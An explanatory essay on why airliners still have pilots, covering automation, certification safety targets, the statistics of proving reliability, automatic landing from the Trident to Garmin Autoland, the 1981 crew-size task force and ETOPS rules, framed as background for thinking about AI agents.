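# Why airliners still have pilots, and what that implies for AI agents

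## What autopilots do and what regulators require

An autopilot holds or follows a flight path the crew has set. The first ones flew before the First World War, and on a modern airliner the autopilot controls the aircraft for most of each flight. Since the 1960s, airliners have also flown approaches and landings automatically with passengers aboard. Yet no airline carries passengers without pilots, and a large airliner always has at least two.

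AI agents now raise a similar question. These are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with little or no human direction at each step. They can do much of a job, but it is unclear when anyone will let them do all of it alone. The lessons aviation offers for AI agents depend on why airliners still have pilots. Part of the reason is that the autopilot does not decide where to go or what to do when something fails.

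### From gate to gate

Before departure, the two pilots study the weather, agree on the fuel load with the airline's dispatcher and check whether any known defect should keep the aircraft on the ground. They load the route into the flight management computer, which stores the planned path and calculates altitudes and speeds along it. The autopilot isn't used for taxiing, so one pilot steers to the runway by hand while the other talks to the ground controllers.

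The autothrottle, a device that moves the engine power levers, can set the thrust for take-off. On nearly all airliners, a pilot does the rest. The pilot keeps the aircraft straight, stays ready to abandon the take-off up to a speed the crew has calculated beforehand, and raises the nose.

The crew engages the autopilot once the aircraft is a few hundred feet up, or later. The flight management computer then supplies the path, the autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow it, and the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the speed. Airline procedures tend to favour using as much of this automation as possible, for both efficiency and safety, according to *Cockpit Automation*, an entry in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary. The pilots may not touch the flight controls for hours.

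Pilots still have work to do while the autopilot is flying. When a controller assigns a new altitude by radio, a pilot reads it back, dials it in and checks that the aircraft obeys. Weather radar shows a thunderstorm ahead, but the autopilot will fly into it unless the crew picks a way around. Approaching the destination, the pilots enter the arrival route and use levers to lower the flaps and landing gear. They usually disconnect the autopilot shortly before touchdown and land by hand, using automatic landing mainly in fog.

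When something breaks, an alert appears and the crew has to work out what has happened, then find the right checklist and go through it. Some failures also disconnect the autopilot, so the pilots have to fly by hand just when they are busiest. A serious fault may mean diverting to another airport. The flight management computer can list nearby airports, but the pilots choose one by weighing runway length, weather and fuel. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a review of 20 incident reports and five accidents for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that pilots found it hard to judge when to stop troubleshooting and start planning the diversion.

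### What observers see on normal flights

"Despite the misconception that planes largely fly themselves, they can't," writes Ambrosi (2024) in *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you*. Ambrosi is president of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union of more than 78,000 pilots in the United States and Canada, and has members' jobs to defend. The claim is accurate for the flight described above, but a union's word should not count for much on whether aircraft *could* fly themselves with different equipment.

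Better evidence comes from audits in which trained observers rode along on 9,155 airline flights worldwide. PARC/CAST, a working group of FAA and industry specialists, drew on these audits in its 2013 report. Aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20% of the flights, and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten was completed as the crew had originally planned it and entered it into the flight management computer.

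A "threat" in these figures is only something the crew had to manage, and most malfunctions would not have brought the aircraft down. The weather category includes both light turbulence and dangerous storms. A change of route may take only a few keystrokes, which a machine could presumably enter. Still, the audits show that an automated replacement for the crew would have to revise its plan on nine flights out of ten and deal with faulty equipment on one in five.

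Failures that no checklist covers are harder to handle. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched out of control near Perth because a software fault let in data from an accelerometer that the system had already identified as broken. The autopilot and the main flight computer both used those data, and the aircraft's documentation gave the crew no specific guidance. PARC/CAST list it among the rare events in which pilots relied on their own knowledge. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, studied 14 accidents of this general kind and concluded that hidden faults and unanticipated failures will likely keep human pilots necessary even with advanced technology. However, they chose accidents in which the crew had prevented something worse, so their sample shows that pilots can rescue an aircraft but can't be used to estimate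 how often they do.

Pilots also cause accidents. PARC/CAST reviewed 26 accidents involving control of the flight path, and investigators had named manual handling errors as a factor in over 60% of them. In roughly a quarter, pilots had trusted the automation too much. Crews make mistakes even on uneventful flights. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, crews that broke no procedure on purpose averaged 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, while those that deliberately broke procedure at least twice averaged 7.5.

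The often-repeated statistic that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents doesn't show that fewer humans would mean fewer accidents. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) points out that airlines and regulators collect large amounts of data on failures but very little on the occasions when a pilot's correction kept a flight uneventful. Without a count of those corrections, nobody can compare the accidents pilots prevent with the ones they cause.

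### The permissions an airliner needs

An airliner that handled all of this alone would still need several separate permissions before an airline could sell tickets on it.

The first is a type certificate, a regulator's finding that the aircraft design meets the safety rules. The FAA issues it in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. It also covers crew size, because the manufacturer has to establish the smallest crew that can operate the aircraft safely, given the workload of flying, navigating, communicating, watching the systems and making decisions.

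An airline then needs operating approval, which is permission to carry passengers or cargo in a specific aircraft and in a specific way. Through this approval, the regulator decides, for instance, which airlines may land in thick fog and what training they must provide. The pilots need their own licences and a rating for the type of aircraft they fly. In the United States, both pilots of an airliner must hold the highest grade of licence, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying.

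US airline regulations also require at least two pilots, even if the aircraft's type certificate allows one. European rules set the same minimum for jets, and for turboprops with more than nine passenger seats, on commercial flights under instrument rules or at night, which covers nearly all airline flying. Several small business jets are certified for a single pilot, but a US scheduled airline would still need two pilots to fly one in airline service.

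### How safe the replacement would have to be

Regulators use a scale that ties the tolerable frequency of an equipment failure to its consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, sets no frequency target for failures that have no effect on safety.

| Class of failure | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
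|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too stretched to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

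The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or one per billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

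The number therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. For the safety of flying as a whole, the baseline is the accident record. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Many were tail strikes and landing-gear problems. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

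Regulators usually require a new way of operating to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, a standard called an equivalent level of safety. If an average flight lasts about two hours, today's crews and aircraft together have a fatal accident, from any cause, roughly once every 11 million hours. The rate that automation would have to match also depends on which airlines' flights it would take over. IATA's 2025 rate for all accidents, fatal or not, was 0.16 per million flights among North Asian airlines and 7.86 among African ones, though the African figure is based on only seven accidents.

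### Why testing cannot supply the number

Running a system and counting its failures cannot practically show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, because the test would require too many hours of operation.

Take a system that fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). An engineer who has just watched T clean hours wants to know how high λ might still be, and by convention rules out any rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

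e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T.

With no failures in T hours, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. Lowering that limit to one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure. Ten thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log 30 million hours a year and take 100 years to reach that total. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

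Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same conclusion from a different theory of probability in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They model an observer who begins with no opinion about the system. After any period without failure, this observer should give even odds that the system will run for the same length of time again without failing, so the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more.

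Fixing faults as they turn up does not help much, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, so part of the evidence from earlier failure-free testing no longer applies after each change to the software. All of this assumes that the tests resemble real flying.

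One in a billion is arguably the wrong target for a pilot's replacement, since human crews come nowhere near it. If the target were instead their actual record, about one fatal accident in 10 million hours, the bound would require 30 million hours without a fatal accident. The imaginary fleet of 10,000 would log that in a year, but 10,000 pilotless aircraft would have to enter service before anyone knew whether they were safe enough. A trial fleet of 100 would again take a century. Flights with a pilot aboard to take over if needed are safer, but their results are harder to interpret, because someone has to judge what would have happened without each intervention.

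### What regulators accept instead

Regulators still certify new airliners by asking for other kinds of evidence, of which redundancy is the most familiar. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and to show that no such failure would be catastrophic. A catastrophe then requires a combination of failures, and engineers can estimate the probability of each failure separately. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present a thousandth of the time and a second component fails once in a million hours. Multiplying these figures gives a combined failure once in a billion hours, and engineers can measure both of them.

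The multiplication only works if the failures are independent. Two computers running the same program share its mistakes. Manufacturers can have separate teams write separate versions, but in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, this improved reliability far less than independent failures would have. Inputs that one team's program handles incorrectly tend to be difficult for the other team's program too.

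The FAA concedes that exhaustively testing a complex system for design mistakes may be impossible, so it accepts a controlled development process instead. The manufacturer writes down what the system must do, checks that the list is complete and correct, and verifies the design against it, with more rigour where a failure would be worse. This is sensible engineering, but the statistical support for it is fairly weak. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded ten times out of ten and there is no other reason to trust it, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. They also note that the one-in-a-billion requirement for civil aircraft excludes software faults. Regulators have long known about the gap. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though it could not fully verify the aircraft's software, as its head of avionics,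 Brian Perry, admitted in a remark that appears in *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical computers.

A manufacturer may also count on pilots to notice a failure and deal with it, provided the warning is clear and the response needs no exceptional skill or strength. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume that the pilots' corrective action is satisfactory. Operating approvals also rely on pilots. PARC/CAST mention that regulators may accept less precise navigation equipment where pilots check the aircraft's position on a map display before take-off.

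Human pilots never had to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, or any other rate. A machine that took over their part in the analysis would be treated like any other system, and it would fall in the bottom row of the table if its failure could destroy the aircraft. The table itself assumes a crew, since it grades the middle classes of failure partly by how much they add to the pilots' workload. Requiring a failure rate only of the machine could be called a double standard, but it also reflects pilots' long service record across a great variety of emergencies, which a new system lacks.

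### Six explanations

The simplest explanation for why airliners still have pilots is that the equipment cannot yet do the pilots' job. Ordinary flights lend this some support, since the crew handles taxiing, radio, weather and diversions. But it may be possible to build equipment for these tasks even though nobody has installed it. Another possible explanation is that a capable system already exists or soon will, but its makers have no practical way to prove it safe enough. Regulators would then withhold approval even after impressive demonstrations.

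The rules themselves may be the obstacle. Airlines must carry at least two pilots whatever their aircraft can do, so if the rules are the main obstacle, change should come soon after a regulator rewrites them. Liability could deter a manufacturer even after it had permission, because with no pilot to share the blame for a crash, more of it would fall on whoever built the system.

The last two explanations concern the market. Pilots' pay, spread over a full cabin, may be too small a saving to justify the cost of developing and certifying a replacement. If so, automation should advance first where crews are expensive relative to the load. Passengers may also refuse to board a plane without pilots. Several of the explanations could be true together, and they are hard to tell apart on today's airliners because they all predict that the pilots stay. They make different predictions about cases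 where a regulator has already let a machine take over a task or a crew member leave the cockpit, or has considered doing so and refused.

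## Automatic landing: full automation that regulators approved

Automatic landing is the clearest case of regulators letting a machine take over a whole task from airline pilots. It began in Britain because of fog. In the 1940s and 1950s, coal smoke made winter fogs so thick that they could close Heathrow for days, and British European Airways (BEA), which had its main base there, had several accidents while landing in poor visibility. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a government research group formed just after the Second World War, concluded that the most promising solution was to automate the landing completely.

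### From test flights to passengers

Airports were already installing the instrument landing system, which transmits one radio beam along the centre line of the runway and another along a gentle descent path towards it. An autopilot could follow the beams, but they were then accurate enough only down to about 200 feet. To guide aircraft the rest of the way down, the unit laid mile-long cables on either side of the runway, and a detector in the aircraft used their signal to find the centre line. The unit also developed a radio altimeter that measured height to within about two feet by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Close to the runway the autopilot raised the nose to soften the touchdown, a manoeuvre called the flare.

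The unit first demonstrated the system in July 1950. By December 1962 it had made over 10,000 safe landings, according to the aviation minister's answer in Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament. By then, better radio beams had made the cables unnecessary. American officials had preferred to give pilots better instruments and let them keep flying the aircraft, but they changed their minds after the FAA sent an aircraft to Britain in 1961 to try the system.

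BEA introduced automatic landing in stages on the Trident, a three-engined jet. At first the autopilot flew only the flare, on ordinary passenger flights in good visibility, while a pilot steered and stood ready to disconnect it. The autopilot then took over the thrust, and finally the steering. On 10 June 1965 a Trident from Paris landed at Heathrow in the first fully automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight. The first "genuinely 'blind' landing" in passenger service followed on 4 November 1966, according to dates from the FAST Museum, an aviation museum. Regulators did not clear the Trident for landings in thick fog until 1972, 22 years after the first demonstration, or for still thicker fog until 1975.

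### One accident in ten million landings

British officials required that automatic landing cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. Airliners were then having roughly one fatal landing accident per million landings, so the officials argued that equipment that met the target would add only about a tenth to the existing risk and would prevent some of the accidents that pilots had in fog.

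Test landings could not show that the system met this target, because by the 3/T rule that would have taken 30 million landings without a fatal accident. The 10,000 safe landings of 1962 showed only that the accident rate was probably below one in 3,300, and the whole Trident fleet had made only slightly more than 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980.

Engineers could still build a convincing case because landings are short and much alike. They could record where and how hard the aircraft touched down each time, then calculate how often normal variation would put an aircraft off the runway. They could also calculate the risk from equipment failures, since a failure is most dangerous in the last half-minute or so, when the pilots have no time to recover and may not be able to see the runway.

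Suppose, for illustration, that an autopilot channel (a complete set of sensors, computer and controls) fails once in 1,000 hours. The chance that it fails in a given half-minute is

p = 30 / (3,600 × 1,000) ≈ 1 in 120,000.

A single channel would therefore miss the target by a factor of more than 80. With two channels, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel is faulty. The safe response is therefore to disconnect both and hand the aircraft to the pilot, which helps little if the pilot can't see the runway.

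The Trident carried three channels working in parallel. If one disagreed with the other two, they overpowered it and disconnected it, and the landing continued. Losing the landing system then took two failures in the same half-minute. Three different pairs of channels could fail in this way, so the probability is about

3p² ≈ 1 in 5 billion,

which is far better than the target. As with any such multiplication, the failures have to be independent, so the Trident's designers gave the channels no common elements.

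### What the approval covers

Regulators divide landings in poor visibility into categories. Each has a minimum visibility along the runway and a decision height, at which the pilots must abandon the landing if they cannot see enough of the runway or its lights. The traditional international limits are as follows.

| Category | Decision height | Minimum visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
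| I | 200 feet or more | 550 m |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 300 m |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or none | 175 m |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or none | 50 m |
| IIIC | None | None |

Automatic landing matters most in category III. Airlines do not use IIIC, the zero-visibility subcategory, because pilots could not find their way to the gate after landing, and fire crews might not find the aircraft.

Category III operations with a system like the Trident's also have an alert height, typically 100 or 200 feet. If a channel fails above it, the crew abandons the category III landing. They may climb away and divert, or continue under the limits of a lower category if the visibility allows. If a channel fails below it, the landing continues on the remaining channels, and the pilots watch closely because one more failure could leave them flying by hand.

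Automatic landing requires equipment on the ground as well as in the aircraft. Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023) specifies a signal from either an instrument landing system or its satellite-based equivalent, which uses a ground station to correct the aircraft's position. Other aircraft can distort the instrument landing system's radio beams, so controllers leave larger gaps between landings in fog. At Heathrow in December 2006, this cut the landing rate from about 60 an hour to 30. In Munich in 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was landing automatically in weather that did not require the larger gaps. A departing aircraft disturbed the beam, and the 777 ran off the side of the runway. Nobody was hurt.

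Wind restricts automatic landing further. The Boeing 747-400 may land automatically in a crosswind of up to 25 knots, or 5 knots with an engine out, and in a tailwind of up to 10 knots. Pilots may land by hand in stronger crosswinds. Fog usually comes with calm air, so the system works best in poor visibility, but pilots have to take over when the air is rough. By the usual estimate, only about 1% of airline landings are automatic.

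The approval therefore covers a narrow operating domain (the stated conditions within which a system may work). Automatic landing requires a suitable runway with protected beams, moderate wind and a trained crew. Someone has to check that these conditions hold, configure the aircraft, abandon the approach if necessary and taxi to the gate. Automatic landing saved airlines the cost of diverting in fog, but it added to pilots' training and didn't remove enough of their work for airlines to fly with one fewer pilot.

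Cost also limited the spread of automatic landing. Thick, calm fog was rarer in North America, and few airports there had the ground equipment, so many airlines saw little reason to buy automatic landing systems. A cheaper alternative to automation appeared in 1989, when Alaska Airlines pilots began landing by hand in dense fog using a head-up display, which projects guidance into the pilot's view of the runway.

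### Garmin Autoland

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed its Autoland system for light aircraft, which often fly with a single pilot. If that pilot collapses, nobody else on board may be able to land. The FAA first approved the system in May 2020. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button, and it also turns on automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure.

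Autoland then performs tasks that the Trident's system left to the crew. It chooses a nearby airport by comparing weather, wind, fuel and runway length, and flies there by satellite navigation, so the airport doesn't need an instrument landing system. A synthetic voice announces the emergency, the chosen runway and the expected landing time on the emergency frequency and the airport's own. Screens show the passengers what to do. Near the runway the system lowers the flaps and landing gear, and after touchdown it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. It does not interpret controllers' replies, so they have to clear other traffic out of its way.

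Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, in Colorado. Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, gives the fullest account. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed safely.

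The synthetic voice had announced "pilot incapacitation", and early reports repeated it. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* attributes the error to these automatic messages. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said neither pilot was incapacitated. It said they chose to leave the system engaged because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure. They were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. The operator also said the pilots could not take back part of the work and leave the rest to the system.

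The operator has an interest in defending its crew, but its account has some independent support. Another pilot in the area told Thurber of hearing someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure over the radio. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the FAA had opened an investigation. On the evidence so far, the flight showed that Autoland could complete a real diversion and landing, but two conscious pilots were supervising it, and the system has yet to rescue passengers whose pilot has collapsed.

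*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, and that the activation in Colorado was still the only one recorded in real-world use. In a statement printed in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, Garmin more narrowly called it the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency", which leaves room for activations that a pilot cancelled.

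### Why the two approvals differ

Autoland does more on its own than the Trident's system did, but it was approved with much less flight-test evidence. Garmin flew roughly 800 test landings in several types of aircraft before approval. By the 3/T rule, even 800 landings without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below about one in 270 landings. Garmin also had to analyse possible equipment failures, and light aircraft face looser limits on failure rates than airliners do. But most of the difference in the evidence required comes from what would happen without the system.

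Suppose the only pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in a million, and the system then fails to land safely one time in a hundred. Both figures are invented for illustration. If nobody else on board can fly, pilot incapacitation would cause a fatal crash on about one flight in a million without the system and one in 100 million with it, because the pilot must be incapacitated and the system must also fail. If the same system replaced a healthy pilot on every flight, it would crash once in every hundred flights.

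The same technology can therefore be safe enough for emergencies but not for routine use. Automatic landing on the Trident had to meet the stricter standard for routine use because two healthy pilots were available and could divert to another airport in fog. Even when the pilot is incapacitated, a crash isn't certain without an emergency system. AIN's *NTSB* (2026), a news report on a US accident investigation, describes a passenger who safely landed a King Air C90A after its pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest. Passengers can hardly count on such rescues, but they make the benefit of Autoland smaller than q suggests.

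An emergency system must also avoid engaging when nothing is wrong, because it would replace a healthy pilot. Garmin put a guard over the button and lets the pilot switch the system off. Garmin also restricts Autoland to emergencies, so an owner cannot use it in place of a pilot on an ordinary flight.

### Airbus's camera-guided trials

Airbus has tried to remove one of the main limits on automatic landing, its dependence on ground equipment. Its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project used cameras and image-recognition software to find the runway. Airbus' *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020) reports more than 500 test flights, but about 450 only collected video for developing the software. The aircraft flew automatically on six flights, each with five take-offs and landings. Thirty successful landings show that the method can work, but by the 3/T rule they would still be compatible with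 a failure rate as high as one in ten.

Airbus presented the project as a way to free pilots for strategic decisions and stated no plan to remove them. Its next demonstrator, DragonFly, came closer to Garmin's idea. Airbus (2023) described tests on an A350 in which the system responded to a crew member's simulated incapacitation by planning a diversion around terrain and weather and communicating with controllers and the airline. Airbus' *Could the humble dragonfly help pilots during flight* (2023) raised the possibility of automatic landing at any airport in the world, whatever its ground equipment. Such a system would add less safety to an airliner than to a light aircraft with one pilot, because an airliner's second pilot can usually land if the first collapses.

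Airbus then turned to taxiing with Optimate, a three-year project that tested its equipment on an electric truck. According to Airbus' *Pioneering the future of flight*, the project was to end with a fully automated gate-to-gate mission on an A350. After tests among airport traffic at Charles de Gaulle in Paris, company representatives would not give Button, a reporter for the magazine *Aerospace America*, initial results or say how they would measure success. *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the project ended in October 2026 with 500 hours of ground testing.

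## The flight engineer and the twin-engine limit: two rules that were relaxed

Airlines kept both pilots after landing was automated, but they have removed other crew members. Regulators also now let twin-engine airliners fly ocean routes that once required three or four engines.

### From five people to three

A long-haul crew in the 1940s could have five members: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Radio operators exchanged Morse code messages with the ground, and airlines stopped carrying them once pilots could reach controllers reliably by voice. Navigators lasted longer. The Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop* describes the British VC10, a long-haul jet of the 1960s, leaving Heathrow with a navigator and an engineer as well as two pilots. Equipment that continuously calculated the aircraft's position then replaced the navigator.

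The flight engineer managed the engines, fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure, usually from a panel behind the pilots. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the job back to Pan American's flying boats of the 1930s, which needed someone to make repairs at remote stops. In 1948, after a series of accidents to four-engined airliners, US regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. The FAA dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began judging each new type by the crew's workload. It certified the DC-9 for a crew of two that year and did the same for the Boeing 737 in 1967.

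Some airlines kept a third person on the 737 anyway, because the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) insisted on it. ALPA recalls in *Aviation's Safeguard* that Boeing required three people on the first 737s, partly because of union policy, but the FAA had certified the type for two from the start. Labour arbitrators decided the crew size airline by airline, requiring three at United in 1970 but allowing two at Aloha in 1971 because it flew in Hawaii's fair weather and light traffic. Wien, an Alaskan airline, had to carry three. When it cut the crew to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike, and they accepted the change only in 1979. United flew the 737 with three people until 1981, more than a decade after the FAA had certified it for two, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

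### The 1981 task force

The dispute became national in August 1980, when the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9 with a digital flight guidance system, for a cockpit crew of two. Boeing was developing the 757 and 767, and Airbus the A310, so the decision would also affect the next generation of airliners. The pilots' union planned a walkout for 2 March 1981. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement averted it and that the government then named a task force.

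President Reagan appointed three members: John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. They had 120 days. They borrowed specialists from NASA and the Air Force, rode in cockpits and held ten days of hearings.

Advocates of a third crew member argued that a third person added a safety margin when work piled up unpredictably, watched for other aircraft in crowded skies, dealt with distractions and provided cover if a pilot collapsed. Most did not claim that two-person crews were unsafe, but they doubted that the new automation would be as reliable as its makers promised. The union conceded that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation left the third person with too little to do, and that a bored colleague could distract the pilots.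 McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to favour the crew size they were used to.

The task force had a lot of evidence, because jets with two-person crews had been flying since the mid-1960s and made 42% of US scheduled passenger departures in 1980. It compared accidents involving two-person and three-person crews on US airlines from 1971 to 1980.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
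|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look better in the first three rows and worse in the last. Three-person crews averaged about 1.8 hours per flight, against 0.9 for two-person crews, so measuring accidents per hour makes three-person crews look better than measuring them per departure. The task force considered departures the more meaningful measure because most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on the 747, which are weak evidence about the effect of crew size.

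Boeing had submitted a study in which two-person crews were safer, and the union had submitted analyses favouring three-person crews. The task force accepted neither conclusion. It confirmed one of the union's findings, that two-person crews more often reported straying from their assigned altitude. In a sample of near-collisions that three-person crews had reported and seen coming in time, the third person spotted the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. But these reports were voluntary and unverified, and the task force saw no corresponding difference in accidents or regulatory violations.

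The evidence on incapacitation was clearer. The task force found 84 cases on US airlines, none of which had led to a fatal accident. In cases with both two-person and three-person crews, the other pilot had taken over successfully at critical stages of the approach, so training seemed to matter more than a third person.

Workload was harder to measure. McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-9-80, had listed the crew's tasks and the time each required, and found fewer tasks than on the previous model. The company admitted that this method left out mental effort. Its pilots and the FAA's also flew the aircraft on a simulated airline schedule, with busy airports, equipment failures and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. They all agreed that two people were enough. The union pointed out that the log sheets recorded many pilot errors even though the workload had never been high. It wanted crews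 of two and three to fly the same demanding scenarios in a simulator, but the task force thought differences in individuals, training and cockpits would hide any effect of crew size.

On 2 July 1981 the three members unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third was not justified on safety grounds. They thought the same could be true of the 757, 767 and A310, provided very long flights carried relief pilots.

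They found the two safety records statistically indistinguishable and inferred that two-person crews were at least as safe. That inference is weak because, with only 74 crew-related accidents to compare, they would probably have missed a true difference of a third. The data, which covered more than 19 million departures with two-person crews, could still rule out a large loss of safety. No comparable record exists for airliners without pilots.

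Manufacturers acted on the finding quickly. Boeing had planned to deliver the first 767s with three-person cockpits, and about 30 aircraft had to be rebuilt for two, according to FlightLogic, an aviation news summary. The long-haul 747-400 entered service with a two-person cockpit in 1989. But flight engineers continued to work on 727s, DC-10s and early 747s, because airlines did not replace older aircraft just to save an engineer's pay. Some US airlines carried passengers on 727s until about 2003, more than 20 years after the task force reported.

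### Two engines over the ocean

A twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine, but it has to land before that engine fails too. So in 1953 US regulators required twins to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, calculated at their one-engine speed. Regulators exempted three-engined jets in 1964, according to the timeline in Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018). ETOPS is the industry's abbreviation for extended operations, meaning flights beyond the normal distance from an airport.

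The limit dated from the era of piston engines, which failed far more often than jets. By the 1980s, new twins such as the 767 could fly as far as many older aircraft with three or four engines and burned less fuel, but the rule forced them to detour when crossing the Atlantic. Airlines pressed for change. The FAA had already extended the limit to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977. MiGFlug's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* dates the first approved transatlantic passenger flight under an extended limit to 1 February 1985, when a TWA 767 flew from Boston to Paris.

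The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (June 1985) set general terms for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. The agency raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988 and allowed 207 minutes in parts of the North Pacific in 2000. Its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) made longer diversions possible, and the Boeing 777 received approval for 330 minutes in 2011.

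Each extension depended on how often engines stopped in flight, whether the pilots shut them down or they stopped by themselves. Under the 1988 terms, the FAA normally assessed a combination of aircraft and engine only after it had at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. Approval for 120 minutes required a worldwide fleet rate of no more than about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and approval for 180 minutes required no more than 0.02. Beyond 180 minutes, the rate has to be below 0.01, according to SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations*.

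The airline also had to qualify, normally with a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120 minutes from an airport and another year at that limit before flying 180 minutes. If a fleet's engine shutdown rate rises above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it and can withdraw the approval.

### The chance of losing both engines

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, each engine has a 1 in 50,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. Take an eight-hour flight that could be up to three hours from an airport. The chance that one of the two engines stops during the flight is

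2 × 8 × 0.00002 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100.

The other engine must then run for three hours. The chance that it stops in that time is

3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000.

If the failures are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities, roughly 2 in 100 million per flight. Dividing by the flight's eight hours gives about 2.4 double failures per billion flight hours. The calculation assumes that the first engine always fails at the farthest point from an airport, so in that respect it overstates the risk.

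If each engine has a shutdown rate of λ per hour and a diversion takes D hours, the chance that both fail independently is 2λ²D per flight hour, regardless of the flight's length. Because λ is squared, halving the shutdown rate allows a diversion four times as long for the same risk. The FAA tightened its shutdown-rate thresholds faster than it lengthened the permitted diversions, so the calculated risk fell as twins flew farther from land.

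| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Independent double failures per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 |

The first row exactly meets the FAA's 1985 target for independent double failures, which was one in 100 million per hour.

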